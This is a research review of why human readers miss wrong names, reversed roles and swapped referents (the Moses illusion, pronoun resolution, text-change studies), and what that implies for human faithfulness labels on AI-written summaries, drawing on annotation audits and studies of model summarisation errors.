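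Grammar can draw attention to a wrong name or away from it. Brédart and Modolo (1988) used French sentences equivalent to "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind" and "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took". People missed far more errors in the second form, which emphasises the number. Baker and Wagner found a smaller effect for subordinate clauses, which often carry background information. Their listeners detected 89% of false information in main clauses and 81% in subordinate ones.

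### More careful, or only more suspicious?

People can report more errors either because they have become better at telling wrong names from right ones or because they object more often to everything. Objecting more often raises recall but tends to lower precision. Kamas and colleagues point out that Brédart and Modolo could not tell which had happened because they did not test matching sentences with the correct name.

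Kamas and colleagues included correct questions in their experiments. In two of them, they sometimes put the important name in capitals, as in "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the ark?" People missed 25% of the errors when the name was in capitals and 34% when it wasn't. Capitals made people slightly better at telling wrong names from right ones, but also more suspicious. In the first of the two experiments, people wrongly objected to 9% of correct questions with capitals and 4% of those without.

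False alarms like these matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a rater checks 1,000 sentences, 50 of them wrong, and performs like the participants in that experiment, who caught 62% of errors with capitals and 48% without. Capitals would increase the number of errors caught from 24 to 31, but false alarms would rise from 38 to about 86. The share of flagged sentences that were actually wrong would fall from 39% to 27%.

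Getting people to think about how Moses differs from Noah worked better than putting the name in capitals. In another experiment, participants who answered a question such as "What sea did Moses part?" just before the one about the Ark missed 30% of the errors. Those who first answered an unrelated question, or one about something the two men share, missed 41% to 42%. The questions about differences did not make people more suspicious of correct questions. Kamas and colleagues concluded that readers match features of a name rather than the whole name. Capitals draw attention to everything about Moses, including what he shares with Noah, while the question about the sea draws attention to something only Moses did.

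Paying people for correct answers did little to reduce the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid students €4 to answer 40 questions, half of them distorted. Some students also earned 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score was worth an extra €12. In two experiments with 613 students, those with the most at stake missed an average of 7.78 of the 20 errors, compared with 8.92 for those with nothing at stake. The researchers put the cost at about €4 for each error avoided. This figure overstates the benefit, because students with more at stake mainly skipped more questions, which carried no penalty, and did not catch significantly more errors. Lack of effort therefore explains little of the illusion, and raters offered a similar bonus would probably still miss most of the errors they miss without one.

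Instructions may improve error detection more than financial incentives do. In a 1997 experiment, van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans asked people to decide whether questions were accurately phrased. Stressing accuracy cut the share of errors people missed from 33% to 18%, although greater suspicion may account for part of that gain.

Hard-to-read type can make people less likely to fall for the Moses illusion, but it can also make them worse at answering undistorted questions. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in either black Arial or a grey script font. Of the 17 people who read it in Arial, 88% fell for the illusion, compared with 53% of the 15 who read the script. In a second experiment, with 60 people and a question about Joshua and the whale, the figures were 47% and 23%. In the first experiment, people also answered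 an undistorted question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Correct answers to that question also fell from 88% in Arial to 53% in the script. The script seems to have made people distrust the first answer that came to mind, whether it was right or wrong.

A related claim, that hard-to-read type helps people solve maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, did not hold up when tested on more people. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. The Learning Scientists (2016), a website about research on learning, reports that among more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy-to-read type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. The Moses result could still be real, because maths problems are a different task. But it comes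 from small experiments, and the related claim failed in a larger sample, so it is a poor basis for designing a rating screen.

### Experts, second languages and typos

Expertise helps more reliably. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the researchers bolded and underlined the errors. They can hardly have overlooked the words, and they knew the subject well. Cantor and Marsh suggest that even experts sometimes use a shortcut to judge truth instead of retrieving the relevant fact.

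Reading in a foreign language seems to make these errors harder to detect. In *Moses or Noah?*, Dhaene, Dirix and colleagues (2021) tested bilingual people in both of their languages. Participants missed more than half of the errors overall, and more in the foreign language than in the native one. The researchers had thought the opposite result was possible, because some earlier work suggests that people reason more systematically in a foreign language. However, *The Bilingual Moses Illusion*, a study of Spanish and Catalan speakers, describes research on bilinguals as sparse and controversial.

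Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, ran three studies to test whether adding a typo or leaving out a word makes readers more alert to a wrong name. The added error distracted people from the wrong name, and the studies found no clear evidence that noticing the error made them read more deeply. If raters behave the same way, someone who has just marked a spelling mistake in a sentence may be less likely to notice that it also names the wrong person.

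### Signs that people half-notice an error

A person who answers "two" may still have an inkling that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked people to answer each question twice, first quickly while a second task took up some of their attention, and then with as much time as they liked. Beucler and colleagues found that people do not necessarily need the extra time to avoid the illusion. This goes against a common view that "two" comes to mind at once and only slow thought can correct it, which would make quick answers nearly always wrong.

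People who missed an error were also less confident in their answer than when they correctly answered an undistorted question. This was true even of the quick answers, so people's confidence can drop in response to an error even when they answer as if it weren't there. A rater who can only choose between "supported" and "not supported" cannot express that doubt. Low confidence is an imperfect sign of an error, though, because people are also unsure about correct statements on subjects they know poorly. Both the quick answers and the drop in confidence tended to depend on how closely related the two names were.

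Eye movements and reading times are harder to interpret. If anything, Reder and Kusbit's participants spent longer on the wrong names they missed. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports four eye-tracking studies and one study of brain responses. Errors that readers caught severely disrupted their reading after a slight delay. Errors they missed produced only weak signs of disruption, and Bohan thought other researchers needed to replicate this finding. Later eye-tracking with true-or-false statements gave clearer evidence of delayed difficulty after both missed and detected errors.

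The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Someone judging whether a statement is true may keep checking it against memory, and a mismatch could slow that check without changing the verdict. Weak effects are also hard to detect when researchers can use only the sentences in which a reader missed the error. For now, whether a rater pauses is poor evidence of whether a sentence is correct.

### From remembered facts to a source on the screen

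In most of these experiments, readers can check a sentence only against what they already know. A rater checking faithfulness usually has the source, which should make wrong names much easier to catch if they look at it. The experiments apply more directly to a rater who compares two answers without a source and has to rely on their own knowledge.

The illusion also occurs when readers need only the meaning of a word, not outside facts, to spot the error. Bohan reports that nearly 90% of people said yes to the question "Can a man marry his widow's sister?", even though a man who has a widow is dead.

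Many of the experiments also give people a task other than finding the error. The answer to the question about the Ark is "two" no matter who took the animals, so a person concentrating on the number can ignore the name. A rater checking a summary doesn't have that reason to ignore the name, because it may be what needs checking. Büttner tested the effect of format by comparing questions directly with statements, and found that people missed more errors in questions.

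The illusion persists even when people don't have to answer the question. Kamas and colleagues had one group answer questions and watch for errors, while a second group only pressed a button marked "distorted" or "normal", a task much like assigning a faithfulness label. The second group missed 38% of the errors and the first missed 37%, counting only facts that participants later showed they knew.

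The test sentences are also unusual. Researchers choose substitutions that people are likely to miss, and often put an error in half of the questions. When Büttner asked people to rate such sentences alongside ordinary ones, their ratings differed significantly in several respects. So a miss rate of 30% or 50% in these experiments can't be used to predict how many wrong names raters will miss in real summaries. A test closer to that task would give readers the correct name in one text and the wrong name in another.

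## Swapped referents and changes between two texts

To catch a referent swap, a rater first has to work out who each name, description and pronoun refers to. An anaphor is an expression that refers back to someone or something already mentioned, and the earlier mention is its antecedent. In "The chair later told the regulator that nothing was wrong", "the chair" is an anaphor, and its antecedent is "the bank's chair" in the sentence before. Readers make most of these links without effort, but they sometimes leave one vague or never make it. A rater who hasn't worked out who "he" refers to can't notice that it refers to the wrong person.

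### How readers find the right person

In *Reading*, a technical report on memory and comprehension, McKoon proposes that readers build a mental model of the people and things in a text. Some come to mind more easily than others, depending on how recently the text mentioned them, how central they are to its topic and where in a sentence they first appeared. The wording of a later reference also matters. In one of McKoon's examples, Mrs. Smith asks John to buy groceries, and John asks his roommate Mike to go instead. If the story then says that "she" couldn't find the car keys, "she" can only be Mrs. Smith, even though the story has moved on to the two men, whereas "he" could be John or Mike.

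When a description refers back to something mentioned earlier, how well the two fit in meaning affects how quickly readers link them. *Working memory, reading ability and the effects of distance and typicality* describes an early study by Garrod and Sanford, in which people read a sentence about "the bird" faster when the text had mentioned a robin than when it had mentioned a goose, which is a less typical bird.

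### Links that readers leave open

Psychologists used to assume that readers automatically find one referent for every pronoun. Greene, McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Pronoun resolution and discourse models*, challenged this with nine experiments that measured how quickly people responded to test words. If reading "she" brings Mrs. Smith to mind, people should respond faster to her name than to someone else's. Pronouns sometimes produced no such advantage.

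Whether readers work out who a pronoun refers to seems to depend on the questions they expect. Stewart, Holler and Kidd (2007), in *Shallow processing of ambiguous pronouns*, used sentences such as "Paul lent Rick the CD before he left for the holidays", where "he" could be either man. In other versions, Paul lent the CD to Kate, so "he" or "she" could be only one person. After every sentence, one group had to answer a question that depended on the pronoun. This group took 4.7 seconds to read the ambiguous sentences and about 4.1 seconds to read the clear ones. The other group answered yes-or-no questions after a third of the sentences, and many of those questions did not depend on the pronoun. This group read the ambiguous sentences as fast as the clear ones.

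*The processing of ambiguous pronominal reference is sensitive to depth of processing* repeated the test with 147 Dutch readers and again found a slowdown only among those who were asked about the pronoun. They also read the pronoun and the next two words more slowly than the other group, at about 342 milliseconds a word compared with 280. The two groups' reading speeds did not differ reliably before the clause containing the pronoun. Readers apparently took more care only over the part of the sentence that the questions would cover. A rater who expects questions about tone and completeness may likewise pay little attention to who did what.

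Researchers disagree about what less careful readers do with an ambiguous pronoun. Stewart and colleagues argue that these readers wait for more information. In a second experiment, the next sentence showed who "he" was, for example by saying that "he" sent Rick a postcard, so "he" must be Paul. Readers took longer to read the name that made this clear (1,062 milliseconds, against 897 after a clear pronoun), whichever man "he" turned out to be. If they had all assumed that "he" was Paul, the first man mentioned, they should have had more trouble when he turned out to be Rick.

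The Dutch study describes experiments by Grant and colleagues in which people read ambiguous pronouns faster than clear ones. Grant and colleagues suggest that readers choose whoever comes to mind first and have to backtrack only if the pronoun's gender rules that person out. The Dutch study found no significant advantage for ambiguous pronouns. When its readers had to say who "he" was in an ambiguous sentence, they chose the first-mentioned man 71% of the time, compared with 54% in the experiment by Stewart and colleagues.

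Readers can also move on without working out what a description refers to. Stewart and colleagues cite experiments by Levine, Guzmán and Klin (2000) in which a story mentioned a tart and later referred to it as "the dessert". When the tart was no longer prominent and the story also mentioned a cake, the researchers found no sign that readers had connected the dessert with the tart. They proposed that readers stop trying to make a difficult connection if the text makes enough sense without it. The same could happen when a news story about two rival companies later mentions "the firm".

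### Passages that name the wrong thing

In the usual Moses illusion, readers have to recall the right name from general knowledge. Cook's (2000) dissertation, *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension*, tested whether the illusion also occurs when the passage itself contains the right word. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* (Cook and Wei, 2019) gives an example of the method. A woman called Terry buys a cello, a violin or an oboe, depending on the version. Several sentences later, every version refers to the instrument as a cello. If Terry bought a violin, this is a plausible substitution and not a referent swap, because the passage hasn't mentioned a cello before. Much as with a swap, though, the reader has to link the later description to the earlier instrument and notice that the two don't match.

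Cook measured reading times, which indicated that readers missed the error more often when the two things were closely related, like a cello and a violin, than when they were less related, like a cello and an oboe. This held even when the passage dwelt on the differences between the related things, so having the correct word in the text did not get rid of the illusion. Cook concluded that readers seemed to draw more readily on general knowledge of how the things were related than on their memory of the passage.

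Reading times are indirect evidence, since a reader can slow down without knowing why. Some of the difficulty also comes late. Cook and Wei describe a later experiment in which people read the sentence about the cello faster if Terry had bought a violin than if she had bought an oboe. By the next sentence that difference was no longer significant, but both groups were still reading more slowly than people for whom the cello was correct.

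Another experiment they describe, by Garrod and Terras, shows a similar delay. After a sentence about a teacher writing on a blackboard, readers had no immediate trouble with "the pen", although people write on blackboards with chalk. They had trouble at the next word, "dropped". Readers seem to accept "pen" first because it goes well with "writing", then check it against the situation. A quick rater could give a verdict before finishing that check.

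Cook and Wei also tracked the eyes of 24 people reading such passages, which averaged about 97 words and appeared on the screen in full. At first, readers spent no longer on the wrong word than on the right one. They then returned to the wrong word more often and spent longer rereading it, but rarely looked back at the part of the passage that named the correct instrument. Of the backward eye movements that began on the line containing the word, 94.1% also ended on that line. When the passage had mentioned a closely related instrument, readers did not look back significantly further than when the word was correct.

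These readers were not told to look for errors, and the comprehension questions were never about the instrument. A rater whose job is to check claims would probably look back more. The distance between the two mentions may also matter. Cook and Wei cite an experiment by Rayner and colleagues in which readers spent longer on a wrong word, and looked back more often, when the correct word was in the previous sentence. When the correct word was several sentences earlier, the error had no reliable effect on either measure. However, Garrod and Sanford found that an extra sentence between "robin" and "bird" did not reliably change reading time, though the description in their texts was correct.

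### Reading the same passage twice

In the text-change task, people read a short passage twice, sometimes with one word changed the second time, and try to detect the change. *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse* compares the task to change blindness, in which people fail to see a difference between two views of a scene.

The best-known version is in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), by Sturt, Sanford and colleagues. People are more likely to miss a small change in meaning, such as "hat" to "cap", than a large one, such as "hat" to "dog". As in the Moses illusion, they also detect more changes to a word when the passage emphasizes it, as in "It was a hat that he lost", than when it appears in a general report of what happened. Sturt and colleagues concluded that readers do not always take in the full meaning of a word, and that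 they keep more detail when the word is in focus. A reader who remembers only that the man lost something he wears on his head will not notice the change to "cap".

Sanford, Sanford and colleagues similarly suggest in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load* that a narrow focus makes readers keep finer distinctions in meaning. Italics also help people detect more changes. Bohan found that readers caught fewer anomalies when the processing load was higher, though that experiment tested errors within a single text.

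However, people do not always miss small changes. *Change detection* (2010) used pairs of sentences in which a word such as "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or "prince". When both sentences were in English, people detected nearly all the changes, no matter how closely the words were related. Bilingual people who read the first sentence in English and the second in French detected more changes when the word was in focus and when the new word was unrelated.

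A likely reason is that repeating a sentence in the same language lets readers compare the words. If every other word is identical, "rose" stands out even to someone who has barely thought about flowers. Translation changes all the words, so the reader has to compare meanings. But some of these readers may have known too little French, since their proficiency was related to how well they did.

### From text change to faithfulness checking

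Text change is the laboratory task most similar to checking a summary against its source. In both, the first text is the standard for judging the second, which may differ from it. The second text can make sense by itself, so readers have to compare the two to find the error.

Text-change experiments test what a reader remembers of the first version. Raters have a large advantage over those readers because they can usually reread the source. But Cook and Wei's readers relied mainly on memory even with the earlier lines in front of them. A rater who reads the source and then the summary without looking back is in effect doing the text-change task, usually with a longer passage and a longer delay.

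Paraphrase makes the rater's job harder. A summary rewords much of its source, so a different word is not necessarily an error, and the rater has to decide whether each difference changes the meaning. Comparing the English and French sentences is more like this task than comparing the English pairs.

Rewording also makes it harder to tell who is who. *Distinguishing Old From New Referents During Discourse Comprehension* discusses how readers handle a text that introduces a desk clerk and then mentions a receptionist. They may consider whether the receptionist is a new person before they infer from the similar meaning that the receptionist is the clerk. A rater who makes the same kind of inference could wrongly accept "the chief executive" as another name for the chair.

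The laboratory passages are also short, so text-change experiments provide little evidence about how raters search a long source. A rater with a thirty-page source has to find the relevant line before comparing anything, and may stop at the first line that contains the right names. The experiments also limit the change to one word, while a summary may have several errors, an error spread over a whole clause, or no errors.

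### Which referent swap is easiest to miss?

In the running example, the auditor warned the bank's chair about the loans, and the chair later told the regulator that nothing was wrong. Suppose the auditor and the chair are both men, and a summary correctly begins "The auditor warned the chair about the loans". The rest of the summary could still go wrong in several ways.

| How the summary continues | What could alert the rater |
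|---|---|
| "It was the auditor who later told the regulator that nothing was wrong." | The wrong name, with strong emphasis |
| "The auditor later told the regulator that nothing was wrong." | The wrong name, without special emphasis |
| "… and later told the regulator that nothing was wrong." | No wrong name, but the grammar makes the auditor the speaker |
| "He later told the regulator that nothing was wrong." | No wrong name, and "he" could be either man |

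The findings on focus suggest that raters would catch the first version most often. The last two are harder to catch because they contain no wrong name. A rater who searches the source for "later told the regulator that nothing was wrong" will find exactly those words.

The version with "he" is probably the easiest to miss. If Stewart and colleagues are right, a rater may not decide who "he" is until other information settles it. In the source, the chair spoke to the regulator, so the rater takes "he" to be the chair and passes the sentence. People who read only the summary don't have the source, and if they resemble the Dutch readers, most will think the auditor spoke. The experiments did not test raters, so this is a prediction.

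Some raters would reasonably say the version with "he" is not an error, since one of its two readings is true. The version with "and" has only the false reading, which makes it a better test of whether raters miss referent swaps. Someone shortening a text could also easily make this mistake, just by joining the two sentences and dropping "the chair".

One clue remains in all four versions because the auditor seems to contradict his own warning. Swapping a different pair of people could remove it. If the source also mentioned a deputy chair, and the summary said that the deputy had reassured the regulator, nobody would appear to change his mind. The titles "chair" and "deputy chair" are also closely related, and either man might plausibly have spoken for the bank.

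## Faithfulness labels: which errors AI systems make and how many annotators miss

The reading experiments suggest that raters let some reversed roles and wrong names through, so faithfulness labels should be missing them. The argument has four steps:

1. Attentive readers often miss role reversals, referent swaps and plausible substitutions.
2. Raters read AI output in much the same way as the people in those experiments read test sentences.
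3. AI output contains these errors.
4. Faithfulness labels therefore record fewer of them than there are.

The laboratory results support the first step, although the share of errors that readers miss depends heavily on the task. The second and third steps need evidence from real annotation.

Even if every step holds, this would not show that raters have a specific blind spot, because they might miss half of the role reversals and half of all other errors. In that case, more careful checking of any kind would help.

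### Looking for errors, with the source at hand

Raters know they are looking for errors and can usually reread the source, unlike most people in the reading experiments. Both differences should help, but Kamas and colleagues' participants missed about as many errors when spotting them was the only task as when it was not.

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested raters under favourable conditions. It used 96 AI summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, so a rater could easily reread the whole source. Three freelancers hired through Upwork marked each summary sentence as faithful or unfaithful and explained every error they found. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.85, which researchers would normally take as a sign of reliable labels.

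Three of the researchers and three more freelancers then labelled the same summaries. The new freelancers first read a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. Each group caught real errors that the other two had missed. The researchers caught only 11 of the 21 unfaithful summaries that one of the original three freelancers had missed.

Some of the missed errors concerned who did what. In one story the narrator, Jane, throws tracking devices out of a car window, but in the summary she forces Margot to do it. In another, a man's husband calls a woman "Karen", but the summary attributes the insult to the man himself. Only one of the three groups caught each of these referent swaps. Subbiah and colleagues note that such errors can be obvious once someone points them out, which suggests that raters overlooked them rather than simply disagreed about what counts as an error.

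Raters can agree closely and still miss many errors, because agreement measures only whether they give the same answers. For example, if three raters all overlook the same wrong name, their agreement on that item is perfect.

The choice of raters also makes a large difference. In an earlier round, Subbiah and colleagues had four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork give each summary a single verdict. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork workers passed 64%, and the researchers themselves passed 45%. Differences in effort probably explain much of that gap. But even the researchers, who had every reason to be careful, initially reached three-way agreement on only 46% of the labels.

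Raters also reject correct text, a mistake that has little to do with the Moses illusion. In *Real-World Summarization*, raters had a long source to search, and experts who checked a sample of the passages the raters had marked as wrong found no error in slightly over half. The second step of the argument is therefore only partly right. People do overlook errors while looking for them, but searching a source also leads to mistakes that the reading experiments do not predict.

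### Which errors models make

Counts of error types go out of date quickly. In *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), three annotators found 65 errors in 300 machine-written summaries, and wrong names were the most common kind. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that the mix of errors differed sharply even between two collections of news summaries. Both studies predate the language models now in use.

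Many counts also combine role reversals with other errors. For example, TofuEval, a dataset described in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024), has a "mis-referencing" category for any event or property in the source that the summary attaches to the wrong entity. This category would include both role reversals and referent swaps.

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) did look for role reversals as a separate category, and found none in news summaries. The study used small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to rewrite 2,000 news articles, each as a summary and as a story told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim or a neighbour. The two models that had not written a text then compared it with the article, looking for six kinds of distortion. One was a role reversal, in which the perpetrator and the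 victim of an act change places.

The AI judges found no role reversals in the 1,923 summaries of the main comparison. If something never happens in *n* cases, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is about 0.16%, or one summary in 640. That assumes the judges would have noticed every reversal. If they caught only one in five, the limit would be about 0.8%. The judges were also looking for swaps between perpetrators and victims, so they might not have counted a summary that confused whether an auditor warned a chair or the chair warned the auditor.

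Models made more errors about responsibility when they had more freedom. Their stories left out the person who did something harmful about six times as often as their summaries did. Park and colleagues give the example of "The army burned the village" becoming "the village burned". The second sentence doesn't contradict the first, so a rater who checks claim by claim will find it supported. A separate AI check found no contradiction of the source in 562 of the stories about more serious events. At least one of the two judges found a distortion of responsibility in 34% of those stories, but both found one in only 27 stories.

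The errors that remain in better summaries may be harder to find. Subbiah and colleagues called an unfaithful summary easy if all three freelancers had marked the same sentence as wrong, and hard if one of them had passed it. The older models produced nine easy cases and six hard ones, and the newer models produced five easy and 15 hard. The two groups summarised different stories, so the change may not be entirely due to the models. Claude 3, the most faithful of the six models, had two unfaithful summaries out of 21, and both were hard.

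AI systems make referent swaps and plausible substitutions, but there is little evidence that current models often reverse roles when they summarise ordinary news. They may do so more often when the source reports something odd.

### When a model corrects its source

Models sometimes replace a surprising statement in the source with an ordinary one because they know that the surprising one is false.

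Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Harmful Factuality*, 2026) took 1,000 Wikipedia passages and replaced names and other details with wrong ones of the same type. In their example, Confucius becomes a US philosopher of the Civil War period. They asked models to summarise the altered passages, rephrase them or answer questions about them. A faithful summary would keep the false detail or leave it out, but GPT-4o restored the true one in about 5% of cases. The rate was 11.8% for details in the first quarter of a passage and about 1% for those in the last quarter. These figures include summaries that mentioned neither version, so the rate among those that mentioned either was higher.

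GPT-4o-mini made such corrections about half as often as the larger GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge are more likely to use it where they shouldn't. Telling the models to rely only on the given text roughly halved the rate.

A rater who knows that Confucius was Chinese will see nothing wrong with a summary that calls him Chinese. Because the statement is true, the rater can't catch the error through general knowledge or an internet search, only by noticing that the source says something else.

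The models in that study are no longer current, and newer results are mixed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models on documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Most followed a single document at least 95% of the time, even when the facts were well known, but a Llama model followed it only 72% of the time on the best-known facts. All five were less likely to follow a document when it contradicted a famous fact.

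*MemoReason* (2026) tested how well models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reason about a text after different shares of its real names are replaced with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the share of fictitious names rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. The study attributes part of the drop to conflict between the text and what the models already know about the remaining real names. This suggests that prior knowledge still interferes with newer models' reading, but the test measured reasoning, not how often a summary replaces a changed detail with the familiar one.

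The same tendency might lead a model that reads about a patient who treated a doctor to write that the doctor treated the patient. Ferreira's listeners made this kind of role reversal, and a rater who expects doctors to treat patients could easily accept it. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they changed names and other details but not roles.

### What a second look finds

Researchers usually estimate how many errors raters miss by having other people, an AI model or both recheck the same outputs. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, first-round raters caught about a fifth of the errors that medical experts later confirmed. The raters' recall was almost the same, at 20%, when measured against the judgments of a second panel of fact-checkers who looked up published sources, but their precision fell from 87% to 75%.

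Recall was low in every group of raters, and lowest among those with the most medical training.

| First-round raters | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 89% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% |

These figures use the medical experts' rulings. The comparison is rough because the groups rated different sets of answers. But the students and AI researchers had to find at least one outside source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. In the Moses experiments, too, experts missed errors in their own field.

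Raters may also have been less willing to object because they were told to expect that many or most sections would be accurate. Bader and Meng's participants likewise read more charitably when implausible sentences were rare.

Raters missed even more errors when they judged an answer as a whole. Among short answers in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "accurate", the highest of three levels. Not all the missed errors were trivial. In 35% of the medical experts' reviews, the first verdict was that the section contained a major error.

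Incomplete labels can also make a good checker look inaccurate. Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 judge the same sections. They first scored it only on the sections where all the human raters agreed, which included six errors. GPT-5 found five of them but also flagged many sections that the raters had passed, so its precision was 2%. After medical experts ruled on the disputed sections, the same verdicts had a precision of 90% and a recall of 71%. Under the fact-checkers' rulings, recall was 80%.

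The second comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because its flags helped decide which sections the experts reviewed. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5 again and scored the new verdicts, which had not influenced the review. Against the medical experts' rulings, GPT-5's typical recall was 67% and its precision 82%, so it still found far more errors than a single human rater.

These results concern whether medical statements are true. The raters had no source document to check the answers against, and recall might be higher if they had one. Studies of faithfulness labels also find many missed errors, but they rarely report recall.

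*Sensitivity of BLANC* gives an early hint that individual annotators miss many errors. Three trained annotators found 65 errors between them, but before they compared notes, each had marked on average only slightly more than a third of these.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked part of DeFacto, a dataset of human explanations of errors in AI summaries. An AI model suggested further errors, and the researchers decided which were real. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the original raters had passed. Across the whole sample, the number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

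The 31% may be an overestimate of how much the original raters overlooked. DeFacto was meant to help improve summaries, and an explanation can do that without listing every error. But leaving errors out of an explanation doesn't account for the 128 summaries, since a single error was enough to make a summary inconsistent.

A similar review covered RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported words in AI responses. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a refined set of labels marks at least one error in 676 responses that originally had none marked. Across all the responses whose labels changed, 39% of the added errors were unsupported generalisations, 25% were mistakes in numbers or logic, and 8% came from a model's prior knowledge interfering with the source. In the example given for this last type, the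 source names a plaintiff "Joe Doe", an unusual variant of "John Doe", and the response gets the name wrong. None of these categories is specifically about reversed roles.

### Raters also flag errors that are not there

Missed errors make AI output look more faithful than it is, and false alarms make it look less faithful. Counting only missed errors would show only how the labels overstate faithfulness.

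Two of the adjudication studies checked disagreements in both directions. Cecil and Freedman applied their method to MedExpert, another dataset of medical chatbot answers. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* compared the labels in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often reviewers overturned the original label. For the news summaries, it includes only cases where both models' verdicts differed from the original label.

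| Dataset | Label said no error, AI found one: label overturned | Label said error, AI found none: label overturned |
|---|---|---|
| MedExpert | 51 of 65 | 27 of 59 |
| QAGS-C | 9 of 10 | 6 of 11 |
| SummEval | 34 of 34 | 21 of 29 |

Reviewers overturned most of the disputed "no error" labels, but also about half of the disputed "error" labels. In SummEval, a summary counted as consistent only if three experts had all given it full marks for consistency, so if the reviewers were right, all three experts missed each of those 34 errors.

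The reviewers may not always have been right. In the study of news summaries, the reviewers were two of the researchers, who used their own idea of what counts as an error and could see the AI models' reasons. Some of the errors that Cecil and Freedman's reviewers found in MedExpert may have been outside its scope, since the dataset was mainly about clinical harm. One of these errors concerned how to classify a cheese in advice on what to eat during pregnancy.

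Suggested errors can sway reviewers, but they don't seem to explain most of the errors reviewers report. In their main study, Cecil and Freedman asked medical experts for a verdict before showing them the earlier comments. The experts reported an error in 65% of reviews before reading the comments and in about 85% afterward, so roughly three-quarters of the reported errors did not depend on the comments. However, the experts knew from the start that someone had noticed a problem with the section, which may have made them more suspicious. In a study by Subbiah and colleagues, a suggestion from GPT-4 convinced raters that a correct statement about a family curse contradicted the story.

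In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding the suggestions. They sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets and had a group of language models label them. When the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either verdict. They found that 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The true rates could be higher, because nobody rechecked the labels that the models agreed with.

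Annotators both missed errors and flagged errors that weren't there. In the summarisation dataset, 16.9% of the labels in the sample were wrong, but only about 11% of all the summaries were labelled "consistent". Even if every summary with that label contained a missed error, more than a third of the wrong labels would have to be false alarms.

The lowest error rate, 6.2%, was for PAWS, a dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Many of its pairs use nearly the same words in a different order, so some resemble role reversals. This is mild evidence that people can label such differences well when two short sentences are side by side. It is weaker evidence about raters who first have to find the matching sentence in a long source.

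Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of automatic checkers. Among the nine that Nahum and colleagues compared, GPT-4 rose from third to first, while a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second to eighth. A developer who relied on the original labels to choose a checker could have picked one of the worst.

Screening raters does not prevent false alarms. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task to mark errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The researchers then checked 108 of the marks and judged 49 correct and 31 incorrect. In most of the rest, the rater had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category.

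A rater's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors they miss. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training. But if one sentence in ten were unfaithful, a rater who marked every sentence faithful would be 90% accurate and miss every error.

### Recall for each kind of error

The simplest way to test whether raters miss role reversals more often than other errors would be to plant both in AI output, give raters the source and count how many of each kind they find. We found no study that does this for role reversals.

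Researchers have planted suitable errors in summaries, but to test how well automatic metrics, rather than human raters, respond to them. *BUMP* (2022) had people edit correct summaries so that each contained one of seven types of error. *GO FIGURE* (2020) inserted errors automatically by swapping names and pronouns. Giving the same summaries to human raters would provide much of the missing evidence.

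In their study of raters, Cecil and Freedman had GPT-4.1 write 140 answers with a factual error inserted. They sent 35 sections to the reviewers because nobody had caught the error that should have been there. They did not report recall by type of planted error, and their categories for reviewers' comments, such as numbers, citations and other medical information, do not separate out wrong agents.

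When raters often miss one type of error, the problem is even harder to see in overall recall if that type is rare. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 100 errors, five of which are role reversals. Raters find 57 of the other 95 errors, or 60%, but only one of the five reversals, or 20%. Overall recall is 58%. It would have been 60% if raters had found reversals as often as the other errors, and few studies could detect that difference. Reversals would also look rarer than they are, because they make up one in 58 recorded errors but one in 20 actual errors.

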